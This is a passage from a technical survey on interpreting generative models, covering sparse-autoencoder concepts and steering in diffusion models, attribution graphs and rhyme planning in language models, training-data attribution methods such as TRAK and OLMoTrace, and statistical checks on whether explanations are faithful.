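The encoder computes a score for every concept from the activity x. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the scores are 0.2, 3.0, 0, 1.5 and 0.4, only 3.0 and 1.5 remain. The decoder then computes x̂, the rebuilt activity, as b plus 3.0 times the second column of W_dec plus 1.5 times the fourth. Each column of W_dec is a *concept vector*. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. The concepts don't come with names, so someone has to work out what each one responds to.

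### Layout, style and texture

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which they ran for 50 steps. They recorded what three blocks of the network added to its internal state at each position, a list of 1,280 numbers. They trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation. Each autoencoder had 5,120 concepts, of which at most 10 or 20 could be active at one position.

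To label the concepts, the researchers generated images from 40,000 prompts and used other vision models to name and outline the objects. A concept received an object's name if the area where it was active overlapped the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. They then tried to predict the layout of images from 5,000 new prompts. For each noun in a prompt, they marked the positions where concepts with labels similar in meaning to the noun were active.

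At the first step, the predicted final image showed nothing recognizable, but the outlines predicted from the network's middle block had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished images. The outlines' accuracy rose until about the middle of generation and then leveled off.

An IoU of 0.26 is low. Marking the whole image as the object scored about 0.2 in the DAAM tests described earlier, though on different images. The middle block's grid has only 8 by 8 positions, which limits how precise an outline can be. A useful comparison would be a prediction based only on where each kind of object usually appears, because guessing that every dog is near the center would often be partly right.

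Tinaz and colleagues also changed the activity to see how the picture would change. To move an object into one quadrant, they added its concept vectors to the activity there and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added a concept vector for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes at every position. Each intervention covered one whole stage, either the first 40% of generation, the next 40% or the last 20%.

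| Stage | Object in the intended quadrant | Image closer to the intended style | Average gain in similarity to the style | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

An object would land in the intended quadrant 25% of the time by chance. The last column uses LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is zero for identical images. Early interventions could move objects, but early attempts to change the style mostly rearranged the scene. Middle interventions changed the style and kept the layout. Late interventions changed only small texture details. The 78% for late style changes looks high because any increase in similarity, however small, counted as a success.

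The comparison of layout changes is uneven because the early interventions were ten times as strong as the middle ones. Tinaz and colleagues needed this strength because some information bypasses the altered block. Stronger interventions might not have helped in the middle stage, where the ones they used already distorted the pictures without moving the objects.

### One dictionary or several

An analyst could train one autoencoder on the activity from all steps, so that each concept would keep the same number throughout and be easy to follow. But the network may represent a dog differently in heavy noise than in a nearly finished picture. The autoencoder might merge the two representations and hide the change, or give them separate numbers, so that one concept seems to vanish and another to appear.

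Separate dictionaries can each fit their own stage. Tinaz and colleagues found that the concepts in these dictionaries became more distinct over time, with the average similarity between the labels of different concepts falling from 0.433 at the first step to 0.344 at the last. However, concept 524 in one dictionary may be unrelated to concept 524 in another, so they compared style changes across stages by picking concepts with similar labels. A poor match between those concepts may explain part of the weak early result for style.

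*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses one dictionary for all steps, but rescales and shifts the activity by amounts that depend on the current step before passing it to the encoder. Each feature keeps the same concept vector at every step, although what activates it can vary, as can how the network scales the result before adding it to its state. Without this adjustment, the dictionaries for the part of the network that processes text had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

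### Details that the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't specify gender, age or race, so its words can't explain how those details appear in the image. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), Zaleska, Popek and colleagues looked for the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 where such details are easiest to read. They generated about 3,000 images from general prompts and labeled them with an image classifier. For each layer and step, they averaged the activity over all positions and trained a linear probe to predict the label from that average. Because the prompts didn't mention the attribute, the probes had to use traces of choices that arose during generation.

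Probes worked better on activity taken just after self-attention layers than just after cross-attention layers, especially near the middle of the network. Cross-attention brings in information from the prompt, which doesn't specify the person's gender, while self-attention passes information between positions in the image. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention combines chance details, such as a hairstyle in one place and a hint of lipstick in another, into a consistent person.

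They tested this by steering. A probe's weights define a direction that separates, for example, women from men. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activity pushes the picture toward one side:

new activity = old activity + α × direction.

For each batch of images, they chose an option at random and steered toward it, aiming for an equal mix. They measured the remaining bias as the distance between the actual shares and equal shares. If 90% of the people are men, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57. For gender, steering after self-attention reduced the distance to 0.085, compared with 0.365 for steering after cross-attention in the same blocks. Steering after self-attention also left less bias for age and race.

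Retraining the layers instead of steering them gave less consistent results. Self-attention layers did better for gender but worse for age and race, so their advantage may depend on the kind of intervention.

Other methods also reduced some biases more:

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Zaleska and colleagues | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
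| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |

DiffLens, which uses a sparse autoencoder on the middle block, did better than Zaleska and colleagues' method on gender and age, with better image quality for both. Latent Direction did better than their method on age and race. Zaleska and colleagues' images matched the prompts slightly better than those from DiffLens or Latent Direction.

They also argue that the network uses different mechanisms to make an unprompted choice and to follow an explicit instruction. Their evidence is that a probe could often tell the two kinds of run apart, with accuracies from 57% to 89%. But the words "a man" in a prompt would leave traces in the activity even if the rest of the mechanism were the same. Also, probes trained on prompts that named the gender reduced the bias about as well as those trained on general prompts, with distances of 0.087 and 0.089, although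 the probes trained on gendered prompts changed the images more.

Zaleska and colleagues steered 100 pictures of "the USA president" toward Barack Obama in a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL. Steering worked in 83% of cases when they used the 20 self-attention layers with the best probes, and in 91% when they used all 70, but using all 70 changed the rest of the picture more. Steering with 20 random layers still worked in 51% of cases, so the choice of president is not confined to a few layers.

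### Readable is not the same as decided

Tinaz and colleagues could read a rough layout of the image at the first step. In the horse experiment described earlier, resampling showed that the same noisy image could still become something else after a third of the run. The first study looked at the position of objects, and the second looked at the kind of object. Tinaz and colleagues also used the DDIM sampler, which in its standard form adds no noise after the start, while resampling requires new random draws.

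In the earlier example of a model that can produce only a dog or a cat, a probe that reads the starting noise could predict every picture correctly if the sampler is deterministic. If the sampler is stochastic, the starting noise has no bearing on the result, so the probe could do no better than always guessing "dog", the more common picture. The network's activity at the first step is identical in both cases, so a probe's accuracy depends on what the sampler does afterward as well as on what the activity contains.

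It can also be possible to change a feature that is already determined. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the layout, yet interventions in the early stage moved objects in 80% of cases. Such an intervention changes the network's computation from what it was in the original run.

| Question | Test | Layout in Tinaz and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature readable? | Predict it from the activity | Roughly, from the first step |
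| Is it decided? | Finish the run many times with the same sampler | From the start, if the sampler adds no noise |
| Can it be changed? | Alter the activity and finish the run | Mostly in the early stage |

A feature may also be decided before a probe can read it. Zaleska and colleagues began steering only after the first 15 steps, because earlier probes were less accurate. They don't report which sampler they used. If the sampler was deterministic, the person's gender was already settled and the early probes did not detect it, perhaps because averaging over all positions removed the relevant information.

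An analyst could use a stochastic sampler to check a probe against rollouts from the same saved states. If the probe assigns a 70% probability to "woman" and 70% of the rollouts show a woman, the probe is measuring how likely that outcome still is at that step, not a settled result.

### Attribution graphs and a planned rhyme

Language models raise a similar problem, because their activity can contain information about later words even if the model doesn't use that information to write them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

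An *attribution graph* goes further than a probe by tracing how internal features contribute to a token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They replaced the layers that process each token position separately with a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. The transcoder had 30 million features, many of which people can name.

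For each prompt, they kept the attention weights from the original run and added error terms for what the features missed. They then worked backward from the score of one output token. The strength of each link is the source feature's activity multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. Finally, they removed weak links and grouped related features by hand.

One graph explains why the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its explanation on the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model wrote "Sacramento".

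"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a model completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

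Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". A separate graph for the word "like" showed that the "rabbit" features had also promoted a comparison, which led up to the word "rabbit". In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in the matching word 70% of the time.

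These interventions are strong evidence that the features influence the line, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The same rhyme in other models

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested open models with probes and a causal method called activation patching. For patching, they ran a model on two first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activity at one token from one run into the other. If the second line then rhymed with the last word from the run that supplied the activity, the model had used that activity to choose the rhyme.

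Probes could predict the rhyming word from the line break in the largest model of each of three families. In ordinary text, by contrast, probes could not predict a token eight places ahead better than word frequencies could. Patching gave a different picture. The table shows how often it changed the rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the activity from all layers:

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
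|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma used the information at the line break. The other two models used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. The percentages come from only five pairs of lines, but the gap between Gemma and the others is too large for the small sample to matter much. Ma and Rui traced most of Gemma's effect to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break.

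Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if an internal representation causes the model to produce a later word and also changes the preceding words to fit that word. They found both effects in a simple task. When Qwen3-14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" help it produce "an" instead of "a".

They found little sign of the second effect in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger Qwen models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports more widespread planning in question answering, where steering affected the article before a noun in all 23 models it covers. This shows that the models can adjust the article, but not that they reliably do so on their own.

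### Covering many tokens or steps

An attribution graph usually starts from one token, which is why Lindsey and colleagues needed separate graphs for "rabbit" and "like". The graph for "rabbit" treats the earlier words of the line as given, so it misses any effect the planned rhyme had on "rabbit" through those words. Attributions summed over tokens miss this kind of effect too.

Several methods from 2026 address parts of this problem:

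- *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in written reasoning and builds a graph for each sentence.
- FlashTrace, which *Tracing the Evidence* describes, starts from a whole stretch of output and follows credit back through earlier generated tokens for a limited number of rounds. Its units are tokens, so it would not reveal a feature for a planned rhyme.
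- *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and naming of features, which would otherwise take too much work for a long answer.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request. The scalarizer would then be how far the activity points in that direction. The analyst would first have to show that the direction affects whether the model refuses.

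Mazur and colleagues built attribution graphs for a four-step version of the image generator Flux. They traced 20 image features at every step. On average, the part of the network that processes text supplied 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

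The graphs also helped correct mistakes. When asked for a white stop sign, Flux often draws a red one, because features for "stop sign" activate a feature for red. Across eight prompts of this kind, the model produced the requested color 36.2% of the time. Suppressing the red feature raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three features from its graph raised it to 82.1%. When the three features were instead chosen by how often they were active together with the red feature, the color was right nearly as often (76.7%), but the object was ruined in 21.7% of images, compared with 13.8% for the features chosen from the graph.

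Each of these graphs explains one feature at one step, often incompletely. For image features, the named features accounted for only 46% of the value to be explained, and error terms for another 30%. The graph also treats the current noisy image as a fixed input, including everything the prompt contributed at earlier steps. The 5.4% at the last step is therefore only the text's direct share at that step, and the prompt's share in the finished image may be far larger.

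## Tracing a generated output to training data

During training, Flux developed the feature that makes it draw stop signs red, presumably because most stop signs in its training images were red. An attribution graph can show how that feature affects a picture, but not which training images produced the feature. Training-data attribution scores each training example by its contribution to an output.

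### Leaving an example out

The standard definition compares two models. Let S be the training set and f the number to be explained, such as a class score. Then the leave-one-out influence of example i is

influence of i = f(model trained on S) − f(model trained on S without i).

Computing this exactly means training a new model for every example. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate it from the trained model alone:

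influence of i ≈ −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training loss on i).

The loss is the model's error on an example, and both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The last two factors estimate how removing the example would change the weights, and the first converts that into a change in f.

Suppose a model has one weight, and training sets it to minimize the total squared distance from the examples 2, 4 and 9. The weight is then their mean, 5. Without the 9 it would be 3, so the influence of the 9 on the weight is 2. The formula gives an estimate of 1.33, because the gradient of f is 1, the gradient of the loss on the 9 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and H is 6. The estimate is too low because H still includes the removed example. Dividing the estimate by 1 − ⅓, where ⅓ is that example's share of H, gives exactly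 2. With 50,000 examples, this correction would hardly matter.

Neural networks are harder. For a network with 35.7 million weights, the Hessian has more than 10¹⁵ entries, and the loss is not a simple bowl as it is here. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the network as if its output were linear in its weights near their trained values. They use a random matrix to compress each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers. Apart from a weighting factor, the score is

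φ(output) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ(example i),

where φ is a compressed gradient and Φ stacks those of all the training examples. The small matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. They average the result over several trained models. In tests on classifiers, TRAK could match a method that trains thousands of models while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, as ContextCite's evaluation did, but they trained new models on random subsets of the training data instead of removing sentences from a document.

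### What generation complicates

With a classifier, an analyst can explain the loss on a labeled test photograph, but a generated image has no label. The analyst can still compute a diffusion model's training loss on the finished image. That loss measures how well the network removes noise from the image and doesn't explain why the image contains a bird. Georgiev and colleagues also note that some training images may be responsible for the background and others for the foreground object, so a single list of training images for the whole picture mixes the two.

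Checking the scores is also harder for a generator than for a classifier. An analyst can test a retrained classifier on the same photograph, but a retrained generator may produce a different picture by chance. Reusing the starting noise helps, because separately trained models produce similar images from the same noise.

Part of the problem doesn't arise for language models, because the log probability of a text is a natural target and its negative is the training loss. The analyst still has to choose which part of the text to explain.

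### Attributing one step at a time

Georgiev and colleagues attribute each denoising step separately, a method that later papers call Journey-TRAK. At step t, the target is how likely the model is to generate the images it could still reach from the saved noisy image. If the model settles a feature such as the horse within a short window of steps, the scores for those steps should mostly concern that feature.

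Two approximations make this affordable. Finishing even one image from step t can take up to 1,000 runs of the network, so they use the predicted final image, which takes one. The probability of an image is also expensive to differentiate, so they replace it with the denoising error. They add noise to the predicted image at the level of step t and measure how well the network recovers it:

fₜ = sum over 20 noise draws of ‖e − ê‖²,

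where e is the added noise and ê the network's estimate. A small error suggests that the model would readily generate the image. TRAK then gives every training image a score for that step. The approximation is weakest early in the run, when the predicted image is still a blurred average.

Several features can form during the same steps. To separate them, Georgiev and colleagues measure the error only inside a patch the user marks. With a model trained on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, patches around different objects led to training images relevant to each one.

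A training image can help at one step and hinder at another. For a generated red car on a grey background, a training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest score in the early steps, when the shape of the car was forming. Later it had the lowest, possibly because its background was different. Adding up the scores across steps could cancel the two effects and make the photograph look irrelevant. In the horse picture, once the horse was nearly certain, horses also began to appear among the training images with the most negative scores, perhaps because these images could now affect only undecided details such as color.

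Scores for steps about 500 apart were nearly uncorrelated. Influence may really change that much between steps, but very noisy scores would also have a low correlation. Georgiev and colleagues used two retraining tests to check whether the scores predict anything.

For the first, they drew 100 random halves of each training set, trained five models on each half, and computed the linear datamodeling score at every hundredth step. On both CIFAR-10 and MS COCO, only TRAK's scores were predictive throughout the trajectory. Plain pixel similarity was competitive on CIFAR-10, especially near the start of generation.

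In the second test, the researchers computed scores at step 400 for each of 50 generated images per dataset, removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images with the highest scores, and retrained the model. They restarted generation from the saved state at step 400, using the retrained model until step 300 and the original model after that. They then compared 5,000 images made this way with 5,000 from the original model alone, using FID, a measure of the distance between two collections of images. For all three removal sizes, removing the images TRAK scored highest changed the generated images more than removing the most similar training images, whether they measured similarity by pixels or by CLIP.

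These tests show that the scores contain information about cause, but not how much. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) report linear datamodeling scores for finished CIFAR-10 images of 0.03 for pixel similarity, 0.07 for Journey-TRAK and 0.10 for ordinary TRAK. They had expected Journey-TRAK to do poorly because it targets the noisy intermediate images.

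Their own variant, D-TRAK, reached a correlation of 0.16, which is still weak. It replaces the gradient of the training loss with the gradient of the squared size of the network's output, a choice they describe as theoretically unjustified.

### Bias from the size of the gradient

During training, a diffusion model sees each image at randomly chosen noise levels. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, show that this can distort the scores. They started from TracIn, a method that follows training through saved versions of the model:

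influence of i = sum over saved versions of (learning rate) × (gradient on the output · gradient on i).

The product in the last bracket grows with the length of each gradient and with how closely their directions agree. If the gradient on the output has length 1, a training image whose gradient has length 1 and agreement 0.8 contributes 0.8, while one whose gradient has length 10 and agreement 0.2 contributes 2.

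In Xie and colleagues' models, the length of a training image's gradient depended strongly on the step and was usually greatest at noisy steps. An image that happened to be trained at a step where its gradient was long therefore looked influential for almost any output. They recomputed the influence of 500 training images whose scores had been near zero, using the step where each image's gradient was largest. On average, the images moved up 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000.

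The Diffusion-ReTrac correction divides each gradient by its length. In one test, each method retrieved the ten top-ranked training images for each of 16 test images of faces. Only 31% of the retrieved images were distinct without the correction, compared with 96% with it. More varied lists are not necessarily more accurate, but a second test had a known answer. It used a model trained on 5,000 photographs of airplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. The uncorrected method often attributed airplanes to zeros and did worse than random choice, while the corrected method traced both kinds of image to the right source.

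The length of a gradient can also be informative, since unusual examples tend to have large gradients. Retraining provides the best evidence on whether to discard it. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, removed the top-ranked 2% of training images for each generated image, retrained, and generated again from the same noise. Their accuracy measure is 0.5 if the pictures change no more than after random removal and 1 if the two cases separate completely. On CIFAR-10, their method, which discards gradient lengths, scored 0.835. Keeping the lengths reduced this to 0.783, and comparing the two images under different noise reduced it to 0.758.

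Rescaling made little difference in Zheng and colleagues' tests, where two rescaled versions of influence functions did about as well as TRAK. The researchers computed every gradient at the same evenly spaced steps, which had probably already removed most of the bias.

Liu and colleagues also tested which number to differentiate. Their method uses the network's output, because the output determines what the sampler does next. Switching to the training loss reduced the score to 0.757, while D-TRAK's squared output gave 0.814. These results help explain D-TRAK's success and suggest that the choice of number matters as much for training data as it does for prompts.

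### Attribution in milliseconds

Accurate methods can take far longer than generating the image. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, started with a slow method based on unlearning. It adjusts the model to forget the generated picture, then measures how much the loss on each training image has risen:

score of i = loss on i after forgetting − loss on i before.

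Wang and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the resulting rankings by adjusting general-purpose image and caption features. For a new picture, the program only has to find the training images whose adjusted features are most similar to the picture's own.

They tested it on 110 generated images from a model trained on about 100,000 MS COCO photographs. For each method and image, they removed the 4,000 top-ranked photographs, retrained from scratch, and generated again from the same noise. A larger rise in loss and a lower similarity to the original picture mean that the removed photographs mattered more:

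| Method | Time per image | Rise in loss (thousandths) | Similarity to original (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | 3.5 | 0.785 |
| Journey-TRAK | 3.6 minutes | 5.7 | 0.753 |
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 7.1 | 0.749 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 9.6 | 0.644 |
| Unlearning | 2.3 hours | 10.7 | 0.580 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 12 milliseconds | 8.1 | 0.627 |
| Fast method | 19 milliseconds | 9.4 | 0.605 |

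The fast method keeps most of the accuracy of unlearning and takes far less time than the 21.5 seconds needed to generate an image. Visual similarity also did better than TRAK, so a method with a causal derivation doesn't necessarily produce a better list of causes. But the results are for groups of 4,000 photographs and provide little evidence about any single photograph.

The fast method learns only the order of the images, so a user can't tell whether one photograph had a large effect or thousands each had a tiny one, which would matter for paying artists. It also inherits the errors of the unlearning method. Retraining Stable Diffusion would have taken too much computation, so Wang and colleagues checked only whether the fast rankings agreed with the slow ones.

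Liu and colleagues trained a similar fast version of their own method. It uses the diffusion model's internal activity and also takes milliseconds. They warn that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

### Comparing how a response develops

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, object that a single score hides when and how a training image contributes. Their method, CADT, looks for training images that produce a similar internal response to one factor, such as the color red. It has four steps:

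1. Add noise to an image and run the network on it with a prompt that includes the factor, such as "red triangle".
2. Run the network on the same noisy image with only that factor changed, as in "blue triangle", and subtract the internal activity. The difference is the response to "red".
3. Repeat this at several noise levels, and record how strong the response is and in which direction it changes.
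4. Do the same for every training image, and compare the records after reducing the weight of patterns that most training images share.

To test CADT, researchers trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate red triangles, which were not in the training data. The correct sources are therefore the blue triangles for shape and the red circles for color. Among CADT's ten top-ranked images, 92.0% had the right shape in the shape test, and 93.7% had the right color in the color test. For shape, TRAK scored 33.6% and D-TRAK 1.0%, although D-TRAK found the right color almost every time.

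The comparison favors CADT because it makes a separate ranking for each factor, while TRAK and D-TRAK make one ranking for the whole picture. Since no training image is both red and a triangle, TRAK's and D-TRAK's scores for shape and color can add up to at most 100%. D-TRAK's list of red circles is a reasonable result when the query doesn't specify shape.

The larger problem is that these percentages measure whether training images share features with the output, not whether they caused it. A program that looked up the labels and returned any ten red circles would score 100% for color without examining the model. A red circle counts as correct even if it had no effect on the model, and a blue circle counts as wrong even if the model learned something about edges from it.

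Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CADT compares internal responses and does not measure the effect of removing an image and retraining. They chose not to use the linear datamodeling score because a random subset of the training data usually contains enough examples of a common feature for the model to learn it anyway. This is a fair objection to the test, but it also shows that any one red circle may have been unnecessary. Leave-one-out has the same difficulty when a document states a fact twice, because removing one statement leaves the other in place.

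The paper does report two removal experiments on paintings in two styles. Compared with removing the same number of paintings at random, removing all the paintings in one style increased the denoising error more for that style than for the other. This shows that the training data matters, but it doesn't test CADT's ranking. In the other experiment, removing CADT's top-ranked paintings changed the retrained models more than random removal did, but a model can change without the feature changing. A more direct test would be to remove the red circles that CADT ranks highest, remove an equal number of other red circles for comparison, and check which removal does more to stop the model from making red triangles.

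The argument that a single score hides the timing has better support. Zhang and colleagues found 12 pairs of butterfly photographs that another attribution method scored nearly equally. The model's internal responses to the two photographs in a pair differed by a median of 0.656, compared with 0.451 for the same photograph under different noise.

### Matching text to training documents

For language models, the most practical tool searches the training data for text that matches the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The largest model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of a response that appear word for word in the data and keeps the longer ones that contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks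 the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and response.

The search is fast because the index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. A phrase can therefore be found like a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the range left to search. With 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 halvings. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

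The results can help a reader check a claim. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data, and the reader could open the document and judge the source. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. If thousands of documents contain a sentence, removing the ten shown would probably not change the output. The model may also have learned the fact from documents that word it differently.

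A source can also affect an output without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when someone renames the variables in a piece of code, OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source first, because each new name interrupts the match.

Matches may also fall outside the part of the output that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. The decision is much shorter than the reasoning, which probably accounts for part of the difference, but the matches still do little to explain the decision.

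Estimating causal influence takes far more computation. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) work backward from the output, much as the unlearning method does for images. They adjust the model both toward and away from the generated text and measure how the loss on each training sample changes. This can detect influence on style as well as on facts, and it doesn't require shared wording. However, the analyst has to run the model on every training sample under consideration. A word search could narrow the candidates first, but it would miss any source that says the same thing in other words.

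## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

A word search and a gradient method can trace the same sentence to different training documents, and both sets of documents may look sensible. Methods that score prompt words, sentences of reasoning or denoising steps can disagree in the same way. Six checks can catch errors in any of these explanations, and the simplest is to ask whether the effect could be due to chance.

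### Sampling error

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 58 of 100 rollouts that keep a sentence and in 48 of 100 that replace it. When both rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07.

If the sentence has no effect, the difference will exceed 0.14, about twice the standard error, in roughly 5% of comparisons, so the observed difference of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. For a difference of 0.05 to reach the same 5% threshold, the analyst needs about 770 rollouts on each side.

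The KL divergence, which *Thought Anchors* used to rank sentences, is also biased upward. It can't be negative, so chance differences between rollouts raise its average above zero even when a sentence has no effect. With k common answers and n rollouts on each side, that average is about (k − 1)/n. For 100 rollouts on each side, it is 0.01 with two answers and 0.09 with ten. An analyst can measure this background level by comparing two sets of rollouts from the same starting point.

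Small samples also affect comparisons between methods. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tests three attribution methods on 60 mistakes by language models. Perturbing the tokens that each method ranked highest fixed all 60 mistakes for two of the methods and 58 (96.7%) for the third, a plain gradient method. If each of the two failures had been equally likely to occur with the gradient method or with the method it is compared to, both would occur with the gradient method a quarter of the time.

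### Many comparisons

If none of the 144 sentences in a solution matters, testing each at the 5% level will still flag about seven. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.00035 and raises the difference needed to flag a sentence from 0.14 to about 0.25.

This strict threshold can miss real effects. An alternative is to use one set of rollouts to pick the most promising sentences and a fresh set to measure their effects. The fresh set also corrects for overestimation, because the highest of 144 scores is probably high partly by luck. If the effect disappears in the fresh rollouts, the explanation has failed.

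In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the mistake on purpose, using a version of BERT, an older language model, that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Some measures of the network's activity still correlated with whether a film review was positive.

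### Repeating the explanation

A new random seed can change the output, the explanation or both, so the analyst should vary one at a time. Rerunning the explanation method on the same output shows how much the method itself varies, for example because LIME draws different variants of the prompt. If two words change places in the ranking between these runs, the explanation can't show which matters more. Explaining several outputs for the same prompt then shows how much more the explanations vary when the output changes. For classifiers, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) similarly separates variation due to the training seed from variation due to SHAP's own sampling.

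*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends repeating the search for a circuit, the small part of a network that supposedly carries out one task, on at least 100 random resamples of the data. The analyst compares pairs of the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 90 connections each that share 80 have an index of 0.8, which the paper tentatively suggests as the lowest acceptable average. Earlier work had also found that faithfulness scores partly reflect choices made in the analysis, so *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis of circuits.

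Similar explanations of the same feature can receive very different scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports a case in which one model described a feature of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from each of five random draws of examples. The descriptions were similar, all about formal or technical writing, but their simulation scores, which measure how well a description predicts the feature's activity, ranged from −0.316 to 0.707. An analyst who used only one draw could have judged much the same description to be either good or useless.

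Stable explanations can still be wrong. For example, a method that always gives the first word of the prompt the highest score would pass a stability check perfectly.

### Inputs the model would never meet

A test that removes text may measure the model's reaction to damaged input. Filling the gaps with a padding token adds another distortion because it favors words whose meaning is far from the padding's, as Amara and colleagues point out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions, and training must have prepared the model for the inputs those interventions create. By this standard, blanking out words is a fairer test of a diffusion language model, which learned from partly blank text, than of a model that learned only from complete text.

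As a control, the analyst can remove random parts of the same length. If this changes the output about as much as removing the highest-ranked parts, the test is probably measuring the damage that any removal does. The analyst can also repeat the test with natural substitutes, such as on-policy replacements for sentences of reasoning, and see whether the ranking holds. With images, pasting a clean patch into a noisy state creates a mixture that the sampler would never produce. Editing the clean image and then adding the right amount of noise avoids this.

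Removing a source can also understate its influence. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that models can write plausible text from memory, so removing a sentence the model used may barely change the output.

### Randomizing the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing explanations of classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and explaining the network again. If the explanation hardly changes, it doesn't describe anything the network learned. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), two well-known ways of drawing saliency maps, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this test.

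A generator with random weights produces gibberish or noise, so it has no comparable output to explain. The analyst can instead give the random network the original text, or the noisy images saved from the original run, and explain the score it assigns to the original output.

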